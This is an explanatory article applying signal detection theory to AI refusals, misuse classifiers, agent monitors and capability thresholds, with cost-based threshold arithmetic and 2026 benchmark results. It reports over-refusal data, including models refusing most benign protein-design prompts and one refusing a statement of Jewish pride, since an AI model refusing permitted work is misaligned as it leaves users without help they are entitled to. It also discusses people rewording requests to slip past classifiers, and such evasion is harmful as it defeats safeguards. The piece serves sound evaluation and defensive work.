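# Signal detection theory applied to AI refusals, monitors and capability thresholds

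## What does signal detection theory say about an alarm?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how a person or device decides, from uncertain evidence, whether something is present. It grew out of work on radar and spread to psychology and medicine. In 2026, several groups of researchers applied it to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. AI developers use several kinds of alarm: models refuse dangerous requests, separate programs block misuse, monitors watch AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and tests of a new model's abilities determine whether it needs stronger safeguards. Each can fail by missing a real danger or by going off when there is none.

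A household smoke alarm has four possible outcomes. When there is a fire, sounding is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no fire, sounding is a false alarm, as with burnt toast. Silence when there is no fire is a correct rejection, and this is what happens nearly all the time. In signal detection theory, "signal" means the cases an alarm should catch, and "noise" means the cases it should let pass.

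Two rates describe the alarm's whole record. The hit rate is the share of fires at which it sounds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fire-free evenings on which it sounds. The rates of the other two outcomes follow from these, since an alarm that catches 90% of fires misses 10%. Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate depends on how common fires are, but precision, the chance that a sounding alarm means a real fire, does.

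### Evidence and a cut-off

Alarms make errors because the evidence is ambiguous. A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, and toast gives off particles too. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use the example of pressure in the eye, which tends to be higher in people with glaucoma. In their illustrative figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses disease at 30 and above will miss the diseased eyes below 30 and misdiagnose some healthy eyes. Lowering the cut-off to 20 catches more of the diseased eyes but also misdiagnoses more healthy ones.

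Signal detection theory generalises this picture. It treats the evidence in each case as a single number, which varies even among cases of the same kind. A plot of how often each number occurs has two overlapping humps, one for noise and one further to the right for signal. The alarm sounds whenever the evidence exceeds the cut-off. The hit rate is the portion of the signal hump to the right of the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the portion of the noise hump to the right of it.

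Eye pressure is evidence that anyone can read off an instrument. But when a person judges whether they remember something, or a language model refuses or answers a request, outsiders see only the decision, so researchers have to infer what they can about the evidence from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

### Discriminability and criterion

Working backwards yields two numbers. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two humps, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). Many authors call it sensitivity, a word that in medicine means the hit rate. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the humps. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

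d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion of the area under the bell curve lies. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas can be derived by placing the centre of the noise hump at 0, the centre of the signal hump at d′ and the cut-off at k. The share of noise above k equals the share below −k, so z(FA) = −k. By the same reasoning, z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) cancels k and leaves d′, so d′ doesn't change when only the cut-off moves. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives c = k − d′/2, the distance from the midpoint between the humps to the cut-off. A negative c therefore means the alarm goes off more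 readily. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c.

A hypothetical classifier reads requests to a chatbot. In a test on 1,000 dangerous requests and 1,000 safe ones, it flags 900 of the dangerous ones and 50 of the safe ones, so its hit rate is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate is 0.05. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is about 2.93 and c is about 0.18. The means of the two distributions are therefore almost three standard deviations apart, and the cut-off is a little to the right of the midpoint between them, so the classifier is slightly biased towards letting requests pass.

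The formulas don't work for a perfect score, because z(1) is infinite. One common correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the totals they are divided by. With this correction, a perfect score gives a lower z(H) on a smaller test. A detector that catches 15 out of 15 dangerous requests gets 1.86, while one that catches 400 out of 400 gets 3.02.

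### Moving along a curve and moving to a better one

The makers of the classifier can raise or lower its cut-off. Each setting gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and the pair at which the classifier runs is its operating point. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots all these pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the alarm never sounds, to the top right, where it always does. If a detector cannot tell signal from noise, its curve is the straight diagonal between those corners. As d′ grows, the curve bows further towards the top left corner, where every dangerous case sets off the alarm and no safe one does. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly picked dangerous case yields more evidence of danger than a randomly picked safe one.

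Suppose the makers now report that the classifier's hit rate has risen from 90% to 98%. Two quite different changes could produce that figure:

| Version of the invented classifier | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Same classifier, lower cut-off | 98% | 19% | 2.93 | −0.59 |
| Better classifier | 98% | 5% | 3.70 | −0.20 |

In the second row, the makers have moved along the old curve, getting more hits but also 140 more false alarms per thousand safe requests. In the third, they have moved to a higher curve and get the same hit rate with no extra false alarms. The number of flags also rises in both cases, from 950 to 1,170 in the second row and to 1,030 in the third, so neither a higher hit rate nor a higher flag count identifies the change. Only a test on safe requests, reported separately, does.

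Mammography shows the same trade-off. In an example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of cancer catches 80% of cancers and raises false alarms for 20% of healthy women. Acting at 2% catches 95% and raises false alarms for 50%. By the formula above, d′ is about 1.7 at the first setting and 1.6 at the second, so this is practically the same test with a lower threshold. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common the disease is.

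Overall accuracy also fails to separate the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say yes. In the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) imagines two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One correctly identifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old, for an average accuracy of 74%. The first seems to have the better memory, but d′ is 2.0 for both because they differ only in how willing they are to answer yes.

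The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Factory inspectors often find fewer defective items as their shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion, so trying to restore their ability to detect defects would usually not address the cause.

Language models show both patterns. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports how two small models did on a test of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies, which average accuracy on cases that need the tool and cases that don't, were 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The first needs to call the tool more often and the second less often, which can't be seen from their balanced accuracies.

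*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether AI agents hold back when they should not act, so holding back counts as the alarm. d′ was 1.49 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 2.06 for its Gemini 3.1 Pro, which puts Pro on a better curve. Between two generations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, d′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer DeepSeek model was more willing to act but had about the same ability to tell when it shouldn't.

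In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied refusals by varying the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Across 13 models, response bias (c) fell from 0.51 to 0.36 as the instructions grew more explicit. Mean discriminability (d′) went from 2.36 to 2.41, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

### What the two numbers take for granted

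According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ does not depend on the cut-off if two assumptions hold: both distributions are bell curves, and both have the same standard deviation. They consider the second, the equal-variance assumption, particularly doubtful.

The assumption that the two humps are equally wide could fail for an AI alarm, because dangerous requests might range from blatant to carefully disguised and so vary more than safe ones. Suppose the signal hump is 1.67 times as wide as the noise hump, and its centre is three noise standard deviations to the right of the noise hump's centre. A cut-off that gives 5% false alarms then gives 79% hits, and the formula returns a d′ of about 2.5. A looser cut-off, with 20% false alarms and 90% hits, returns about 2.1. The lower d′ makes the detector look worse, although only the cut-off has changed.

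Researchers cannot tell from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates whether the signal and noise distributions have equal variance. They need several operating points, which they can get by collecting graded ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. They then plot the ROC curve with z(H) on the vertical axis and z(FA) on the horizontal axis. If both distributions are normal, the result is a straight line whose slope is the noise standard deviation divided by the signal standard deviation, so equal variances give a slope of 1.

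Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran this check on three small language models answering factual questions. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the probability that the model gave its own answer. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. The result doesn't carry over directly to refusals, because recognising one's own correct answers is a different task from recognising danger. It is still a reason to distrust small differences in d′ between alarms that run at very different operating points. Gupta and Tanwisuth's ROC curves for refusals assume equal variance, because a model that only refuses or complies has no visible cut-off for an experimenter to vary.

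The choice of test cases also affects c, because c is measured from the midpoint between the humps, so anything that moves a hump moves c. In the third row of the table above, c fell although the classifier treated safe requests exactly as before. Similarly, if a test is filled with safe requests that look alarming, the noise hump shifts to the right, and both d′ and c fall with no change in the model. Dong and colleagues warn against comparing criteria across benchmarks for this reason.

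Some psychologists have doubted that the evidence comes in degrees. Landy's handbook chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a rival "threshold" model in which the observer is in one of two internal states, "detect" or "no-detect", and can get more hits only by sometimes answering yes in the second state. The resulting ROC is a pair of straight lines instead of a smooth curve. A crude list of banned words would behave much like this, because a request either matches or doesn't, and there is no cutoff to adjust. Wixted thinks that people's ability to report being 80% or 90% sure counts against the threshold model for human observers.

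### From radar to the clinic

The idea that perception is noisy measurement goes back to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 explained people's mistakes in comparing weights by random variation in the nervous system. The modern theory came from radar, where operators had to tell the echo of an aircraft from clutter; the "receiver" in the name of the ROC curve is a radio receiver. Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, credits radar researchers of the early 1950s, who drew on statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. The psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the theory to human vision in 1954, and David Green and Swets published the standard book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966. The theory also helped explain why radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, a problem the president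 of the Radiological Society of North America had pointed out in 1949. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this was partly because they used different criteria, and radiologists later learned to screen all images with a lenient criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict one. By 1976 Metz, Starr and Lusted, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, were using ROC analysis to work out the benefit of a diagnosis, and the method became the standard way to assess diagnostic tests.

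### Four alarms in AI

To apply the theory to AI, researchers must first decide what counts as a signal and what counts as an alarm. Gupta and Tanwisuth treat an unsafe request as the signal and an outright refusal as the alarm. A model that asks a clarifying question or offers safer help therefore counts as raising no alarm, though many people would call that the right response to a doubtful request. Researchers must also decide which requests to label unsafe. This is usually harder than establishing whether there was a fire, because a question about toxins may be dangerous from one person and harmless from another. Any mislabelled case distorts the measured rates.

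Capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop, fit least comfortably. The "cases" are whole models. A developer tests only a handful of them in a year and may never learn which were truly dangerous, so nobody can count a hit rate as one would for a classifier that has read a million requests. The four outcomes still apply:

| Alarm | Signal | What the alarm does | Miss | False alarm |
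|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A request that the model should not fulfil | The model declines to answer | The model gives dangerous help | The model turns down a request it should have answered (over-refusal) |
| Misuse classifiers | A request or answer that would help someone do serious harm | A separate program blocks the exchange, or passes the request to a less capable model (fallback) | The dangerous answer reaches the user | A legitimate user gets no answer, or a weaker one |
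| Monitors | A harmful action by an AI agent, or a conversation that points to harm by a user | The monitor flags the case, for a reviewer or for automatic blocking | The harmful act goes ahead unnoticed | A reviewer spends time on a harmless case, an agent's work stops, or an innocent user comes under suspicion |
| Capability thresholds | A model with a dangerous level of ability | The developer adds safeguards, or stops development or release | A dangerous model goes out without the safeguards it needs | The developer delays or restricts a model that lacks the ability |

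## Where should the threshold go when the two errors cost different amounts?

Few people would say that helping someone build a weapon is only as bad as refusing a student's chemistry question. In 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived a formula for setting the threshold when one error is worse than the other, and Swets and colleagues recommend it for diagnoses of every kind, from cancer to cracks in aircraft wings. The formula requires knowing how common the danger is and how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss.

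### The expected-cost rule

Take a single request. A classifier has read it, and given that evidence the probability that the request is harmful is P. Correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the request costs something only if it is safe, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − P) × the cost of a false alarm. Letting it pass has an expected cost of P × the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

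P / (1 − P) > cost of false alarm / cost of miss

P depends partly on the evidence and partly on the base rate, p, the share of all requests that are harmful. Bayes' theorem separates the two: P / (1 − P) equals p / (1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the signal hump at that amount of evidence divided by the height of the noise hump. Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule. Flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds β, where

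β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of false alarm / cost of miss]

Swets and colleagues also count the benefits of correct decisions. That changes little, because the benefit of a hit is added to the cost of a miss, and the benefit of a correct rejection to the cost of a false alarm. They say that anyone who cannot estimate the separate amounts can use their ratio instead.

If both humps are bell curves of the same width, the likelihood ratio at a point t standard deviations to the right of the midpoint is e raised to the power d′t. Setting that equal to β gives the best criterion, c = ln β / d′. Landy points out that because the logarithm of a product is a sum, base rates and costs shift the cut-off independently. Rarity moves it to the right, and costly misses move it to the left. Both effects apply in airport baggage screening and radiology, because bombs and tumours are rare and missing one can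 be disastrous.

Suppose a chatbot gets ten million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful (one in 100,000), its classifier has a d′ of 3, and a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. Then the best β is 100,000 / 10,000 = 10, which puts the cut-off ln 10 / 3 = 0.77 standard deviations to the right of the midpoint. The cut-off is 0.73 standard deviations below the centre of the signal distribution, so the hit rate is about 77%, and 2.27 above the centre of the noise distribution, so the false-alarm rate is about 1.2%. The classifier catches about 77 harmful requests a day and flags about 117,000 safe ones, so about one flagged request in 1,500 is harmful.

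This cut-off gives the lowest total loss when one miss counts as much as 10,000 false alarms, even though the alarm looks terrible. Its 23 misses count as about 232,000 false alarms, and the actual false alarms bring the total to 349,000. Without a classifier, the 100 misses would count as a million. A cut-off at the midpoint would produce only seven misses but 668,000 false alarms, for a total of 735,000.

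The best setting changes a great deal with the price of a miss:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 77% | 1.2% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 93% | 6.7% | 1 in 7,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 99% | 23% | 1 in 23,500 |

In the last row, the classifier stops nearly every harmful request but also almost a quarter of the safe ones. All three rows use the same classifier, and someone who thinks a miss is a hundred times worse than it is assumed to be in the first row should prefer the last.

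Landy reports that when experimenters change the base rate or the payoffs, people usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not as far as the rule requires, and that they choose especially badly when one of the two cases is much rarer than the other. This is a reason to calculate the threshold explicitly rather than rely on intuition.

### Rare dangers and precision

The low precision in the table comes from the base rate. Precision is

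pH / [pH + (1 − p)FA]

and when danger is rare this is never much more than p / FA, however good the hit rate. For even half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate itself.

People tend to overlook this, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

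Axelsson studied software that detects intruders in computer systems. He imagined a small installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, and has one security officer, who probably has other duties. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would still be 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the officer would get 100 false alarms a day and precision would be about 2%, so the false-alarm rate matters much more here than the hit rate. Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. He concluded that the limiting factor for such a system is its ability to suppress false alarms.

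Axelsson thought that a security officer would soon ignore an alarm that was wrong half the time, yet the cost rule above leads to one that is wrong 1,499 times in 1,500. The two can be reconciled because the rule assumes that the thousandth false alarm does no more harm than the first. That is roughly true if the response is automatic, such as a refusal or a second automated check, but not if a person has to respond, because every false alarm makes that person a little less likely to act on the next real one. Axelsson's 50% is a rough guide, since he had no experiments on security officers and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. But if alarms go to people, the harm assigned to a false alarm has to include the lost attention.

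### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

Many organisations would not want to say how much harm a miss does, and many don't know the base rate. They can instead set a maximum false-alarm rate and get as many hits as possible within it. This approach is named after Neyman and Pearson, who in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933) looked for rules of behaviour that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run, without promising the truth in any single case. The best detector under this limit again flags whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds some value, which the limit determines.

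Neyman and Pearson wrote that mathematics can show how to control the risks of the two errors, but that striking the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". They gave the example of Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends, they wrote, on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views.

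A limit on false alarms still implies a relative cost for the two errors, which can be found by running the cost rule backwards. Suppose the makers of the classifier above decide to flag at most 0.1% of safe requests. Their cut-off must then lie 3.09 standard deviations above the centre of the noise hump, where the classifier catches 46% of harmful requests. This cut-off is 1.59 to the right of the midpoint, so β is e^(3 × 1.59), or about 118. With one request in 100,000 harmful, that β is right only if a miss is about 850 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who believes it is 10,000 times as bad should find the 0.1% limit much too strict, even though the limit sounds like a purely technical standard.

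Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, show the general link between limiting an error rate and weighting errors by cost. To solve a problem with a limit, mathematicians commonly add a penalty for the limited quantity and adjust its size until the limit holds. With the penalty fixed, the problem becomes ordinary cost minimisation, and the penalty helps determine how heavily an error counts. In Tian and Feng's example, the limit is on misses, because failing to treat a sick person is the graver error. Applied to the chatbot, a 5% limit on misses would produce false alarms on 8.8% of safe requests and imply that a miss is as bad as about 154,000 false alarms. The choice of which error to limit can therefore matter more than the exact limit.

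Medical researchers often choose the cut-off that maximises the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, a quantity called Youden's index. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this index weights the two errors equally only when half the population is ill, although its inventor described it as treating them as equally undesirable. If a quarter is ill, one miss counts as much as three false alarms, and if three quarters are ill, the ratio is reversed. For the chatbot, one miss would count as much as about 100,000 false alarms. More generally, Smits points out that any cut-off in use is the best one for some cost ratio, whether or not anybody had that ratio in mind.

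Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s in which technicians at 17 bases inspected the same 149 pieces of metal for cracks. 121 of the technicians used ultrasound, and with no common cut-off, their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%.

A limit on errors is also hard to guarantee, because developers have to estimate the false-alarm rate from a sample. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test on 10,000 safe requests yields about ten false alarms, give or take three. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) notes that no method that converges on the ideal classifier as data accumulate can guarantee that it meets the limit on a finite sample. A developer that promises a rate of no more than 0.1% should therefore aim somewhat lower.

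### Limited reviewers and second looks

So far, each decision has been independent of the others. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes such decisions from those where only a limited number of cases can be selected, as when people review the flags. If reviewers can read 1,000 requests a day, the sensible policy is to rank all ten million by the strength of the evidence and send the top 1,000. The threshold is then the strength of the evidence for the thousandth request.

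With a d′ of 3, those 1,000 would include about 23 of the 100 harmful requests. Precision is 2.3%, far better than before, but 77 harmful requests get through. At this staffing level, the organisation is in effect treating a miss as equal to about 126 false alarms. If it really thinks a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the cost rule implies that it should hire more reviewers. A second thousand reviews would catch about six more harmful requests, which would justify 60,000 false alarms but add only about 1,000. Moving the cut-off cannot help while the reviewers can read only 1,000 requests.

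A remedy that needs fewer resources is to screen in two stages. The first stage checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a slower, more discriminating second stage, which decides. A false alarm at the first stage then leads only to a second look, not a refusal, so the first cut-off can be much more lenient. Smits says a first medical screen should favour hits, since a positive result only sends the person to a doctor. Several AI developers' misuse classifiers and agent monitors work this way.

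In the chatbot example, suppose a wrong refusal is 100 times as bad as a second look. A miss, which is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, is then a million times as bad as a second look. The first stage should therefore run at the setting in the last row of the table, where it sends 99 of the 100 harmful requests to the second stage, along with 2.3 million safe ones. About one in 23,500 of the requests it sends is harmful. If the second stage has a d′ of 4 and draws on independent evidence, its best cut-off catches 96% of the harmful requests that reach it and flags 1.3% of the safe ones. Together, the two stages stop 95 harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 31,000 safe ones, compared with 77 and 117,000 for the single classifier.

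Much of that gain depends on the two stages making independent errors. If the same innocent features cause false alarms at both stages, the second will confirm the first one's mistakes. The second stage also can't correct a first-stage miss, because it never receives the request. And precision can still be low after two stages. Swets and colleagues describe HIV screening of a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom carry the virus. An employee who tested positive on both the screening test and the more conclusive confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of being infected.

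### Objections to the rule

Some harms seem impossible to quantify. The 2026 paper on Neyman–Pearson classification makes this point even about routine disease screening, where errors cause anxiety and pain. Medicine can at least measure both kinds of error in a common unit. In a worked example from the National Academies, early detection of a disease adds half a year of life and a false positive carries a risk equivalent to losing 0.05 years, so a miss is as bad as ten false alarms. There is no such unit for comparing an engineered epidemic with a researcher's wasted afternoon.

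If the cost of an epidemic is set to infinity, β is zero and the classifier must flag every request. A developer that answers any request with even the slightest chance of being harmful is therefore already treating the cost as finite. The average miss also costs less than the catastrophe, since most missed requests lead to nothing. If one miss in a million leads to a disaster as bad as ten billion false alarms, the average miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. Nobody knows such figures precisely, but the cut-off depends on the logarithm of β, so a rough order of magnitude is useful, and Smits argues that it can be enough to know which error matters more. Another check is to work out what cost ratio the present threshold implies and ask whether anyone would defend it in public. Developers, users and possible victims may well give different answers.

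The objection still has some force against averaging the costs of errors. Neyman and Pearson justified their rules by how they perform over many decisions, and a large enough disaster may leave no later decisions to average it over. Someone who takes that view can set a limit on misses first and accept whatever false-alarm rate follows.

A second difficulty is that nobody has counted the harmful requests. Axelsson conceded that his own base rates were subjective. Base rates also take a lot of work to measure. A developer would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen requests and find nothing harmful to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. The base rate also varies between populations. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers of HIV tests chose their cut-offs when the tests were for screening donated blood, and left them unchanged when doctors began using the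 tests to diagnose people. The estimated number of infected people ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With costs held constant, the best β would fall from about 3,000 for the first group to nearly 1 for the second.

A false-alarm limit avoids part of this problem. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes methods that control an error rate without using base rates. These methods keep the false-alarm rate for safe requests within the limit, but the implied cost of a miss still depends on the base rate. If harmful requests are ten times rarer than the classifier's makers assume, their 0.1% limit implies that a miss costs as much as 8,500 false alarms instead of 850. The cost rule can tolerate moderate errors in the estimated base rate. In the first chatbot example, a developer that believed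 harmful requests were ten times as common as they are would set the cut-off too low and roughly double its total costs. One that believed they were ten times rarer than they are would raise its costs by about half. Both would still be better off than with no classifier.

The objection from adversaries is more fundamental, because it disputes that the two humps are fixed. Unlike a fire setting off a smoke alarm, a person who wants dangerous help can reword a request until it passes. Axelsson expected intruders to adapt too, because a detector's makers cannot keep its signatures (the patterns it looks for) secret once it is on the market, and skilled attackers will vary their techniques. In the largest evaluation he reviewed, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems.

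Disguise moves the signal hump to the left. If it cuts d′ from 3 to 2 while the cut-off stays put, the chatbot's hit rate falls from 77% to 39%, but the false-alarm rate, which developers can measure more easily, doesn't change. Resetting the cut-off hardly helps, because with the same β of 10, the best cut-off for the weaker classifier is only about a tenth of a standard deviation lower and raises the hit rate to just 44%. The remedy for a lower d′ is therefore a better detector. The hit rate used in the calculation has to come from tests in which people try hard to get past the classifier, and those tests have to be repeated as people's methods improve.

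Repeated attempts are a separate problem. At a hit rate of 77%, someone who tries five independent rewordings has a 73% chance of getting at least one through, but the attempts also leave a record. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is costly, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. A developer could similarly judge accounts instead of single requests and act only after, say, three flags in five requests. By the same arithmetic, that would catch 91% of those persistent users and only about 16 in a million ordinary ones. The second figure depends on flags falling on innocent users at random, which they don't. A virologist who asks five ordinary questions about her work may set off the classifier every time.

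## When a model refuses more, has it become better at spotting danger?

Developers can set a language model's cut-off for refusing only indirectly, through its training and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The simplest way to get more refusals is to write a more cautious system prompt, and Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how this affects both kinds of error.

One experiment on 13 models kept the users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt. It used 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority: answer directly, refuse unsafe requests, ask about unclear ones, rely on evidence, obey higher-ranking instructions, distrust instructions inside quoted text, offer safe alternatives, or treat harmful text as material to analyse. Every family had vague versions ("Be safety-first when responding"), explicit versions that said when the priority applies,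 and explicit versions that also had a rule for doubtful cases. Ten of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. These ten received 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones under each prompt.

### Cautious prompts and better models

All 13 models refused more readily under "refuse" prompts (mean c = 0.302) than under "answer" prompts (mean c = 0.553). At those values of c, a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, would refuse 82% of unsafe requests under "refuse" prompts instead of 74%, and 6.7% of safe ones instead of 4.0%.

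To compare the sizes of the effects, Gupta and Tanwisuth used partial η², the share of the variation that one factor explains after allowing for the others:

| Factor | Partial η² for c | Partial η² for d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered | .942 | .914 |
| Prompt family | .286 | .080 |
| Clarity of the prompt | .188 | .014 |

Changing the prompt affected models' willingness to refuse much more than their ability to tell safe from unsafe, while changing the model greatly affected both. Prompts had some effect on d′, the measure of that ability, which averaged 2.46 under "answer" prompts and 2.25 under prompts to rely on evidence. But most of the other differences between prompt families were too small to distinguish from chance, and their direction varied from model to model.

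The study is weak evidence for ranking models. Its d′ values run from 0.98 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but because of the expense, it tested the three frontier models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5) on only 28 to 30 requests each. The 28 requests that all 13 models answered include eight unsafe ones, so missing one lowers a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The finding about prompts doesn't depend on these three models. Among the ten open-weight models alone, prompt family explained 36.0% of the variation in c and 6.3% of the variation in d′.

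A cautious prompt can also reduce a model's discriminability, so prompts don't always move only the criterion. When Cacioli gave a conservative system prompt to small models answering factual questions, discriminability fell by 0.11 to 0.25, and the criterion moved by at most 0.11.

### The false-alarm side

Models seldom refuse plainly innocent requests, so researchers measure false alarms with safe requests that look dangerous. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of such requests: XSTest, which has 250 handwritten prompts in ten categories, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000. The share of these prompts that a model refuses is its false-alarm rate, though this rate is higher than it would be in everyday use.

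Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both sides for 21 open-weight models. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Benign requests refused | Toxic requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

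DeepSeek-R1 is the best of the five models on over-refusal alone, but it answers almost a third of the toxic requests harmfully. Falcon beats Qwen on harmful answers alone by a sixth of a percentage point, but it refuses about twelve times as many benign requests. Airavata refuses by far the most and still gives harmful answers to more than one toxic request in ten. In one false alarm, Llama refused to respond to someone who had written that they were proud to be Jewish.

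If models differed only in their criteria, they would all lie on one ROC curve, and those that refused more benign requests would give fewer harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03) and concluded that a model's refusal rate carries essentially no information about its vulnerability. That conclusion is too strong, because a sample of 21 models is compatible with any correlation between about −0.46 and 0.41. OR-Bench, which tested 32 models, found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests. The table does show that the trade-off isn't fixed, since Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both.

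### Both sides in 2026

RefusalBench covers 19 models available in May 2026. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 protein-design tasks and gave each one three targets of increasing biological risk. One task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human receptor in the benign version, a tuberculosis protein in the borderline version, and a staphylococcus toxin in the "dual-use" version. The models' refusal rates over all 141 prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

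Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 both refused every time on a separate set of 15 prompts with plainly harmful aims. But Kimi also refused about 95% of the main benchmark, which means it refused more than 80% of the benign prompts. Grok ranked seventh in overall refusals but first on Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, with 0.79. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B refused almost none of the harmful prompts.

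One weakness of J is that, unlike d′, it changes when only the cut-off moves. Weidener and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no better detection of dual-use prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model had become worse at telling dual-use prompts from benign ones. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dual-use prompts and 25% of benign ones, which gives a J of 0.74 and a d′ of 3. If its cut-off falls until it refuses 74% of benign prompts, J drops by 65% to 0.26 while d′ stays at 3. The hit rate barely rises because it was already 99%.

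People can also disagree about whether refusing a dual-use prompt should count as a hit. These prompts still have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote. Someone who thinks a model should help with that research would count the same refusal as a false alarm.

Anthropic publishes both rates in the system cards that accompany its new models. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused 0.06% of benign ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 99.27% and 0.71%. If harmless responses count as hits, Mythos Preview has a d′ of about 5.3 against 4.9 for Opus 4.6, and a c of 0.61 against 0.01. The main difference is therefore that Mythos Preview is less ready to refuse, though its result on harmful requests alone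 looks like a step backwards. A single criterion also averages over topics on which a model may be strict or lax. Here, nearly all of the gap on harmful requests came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%.

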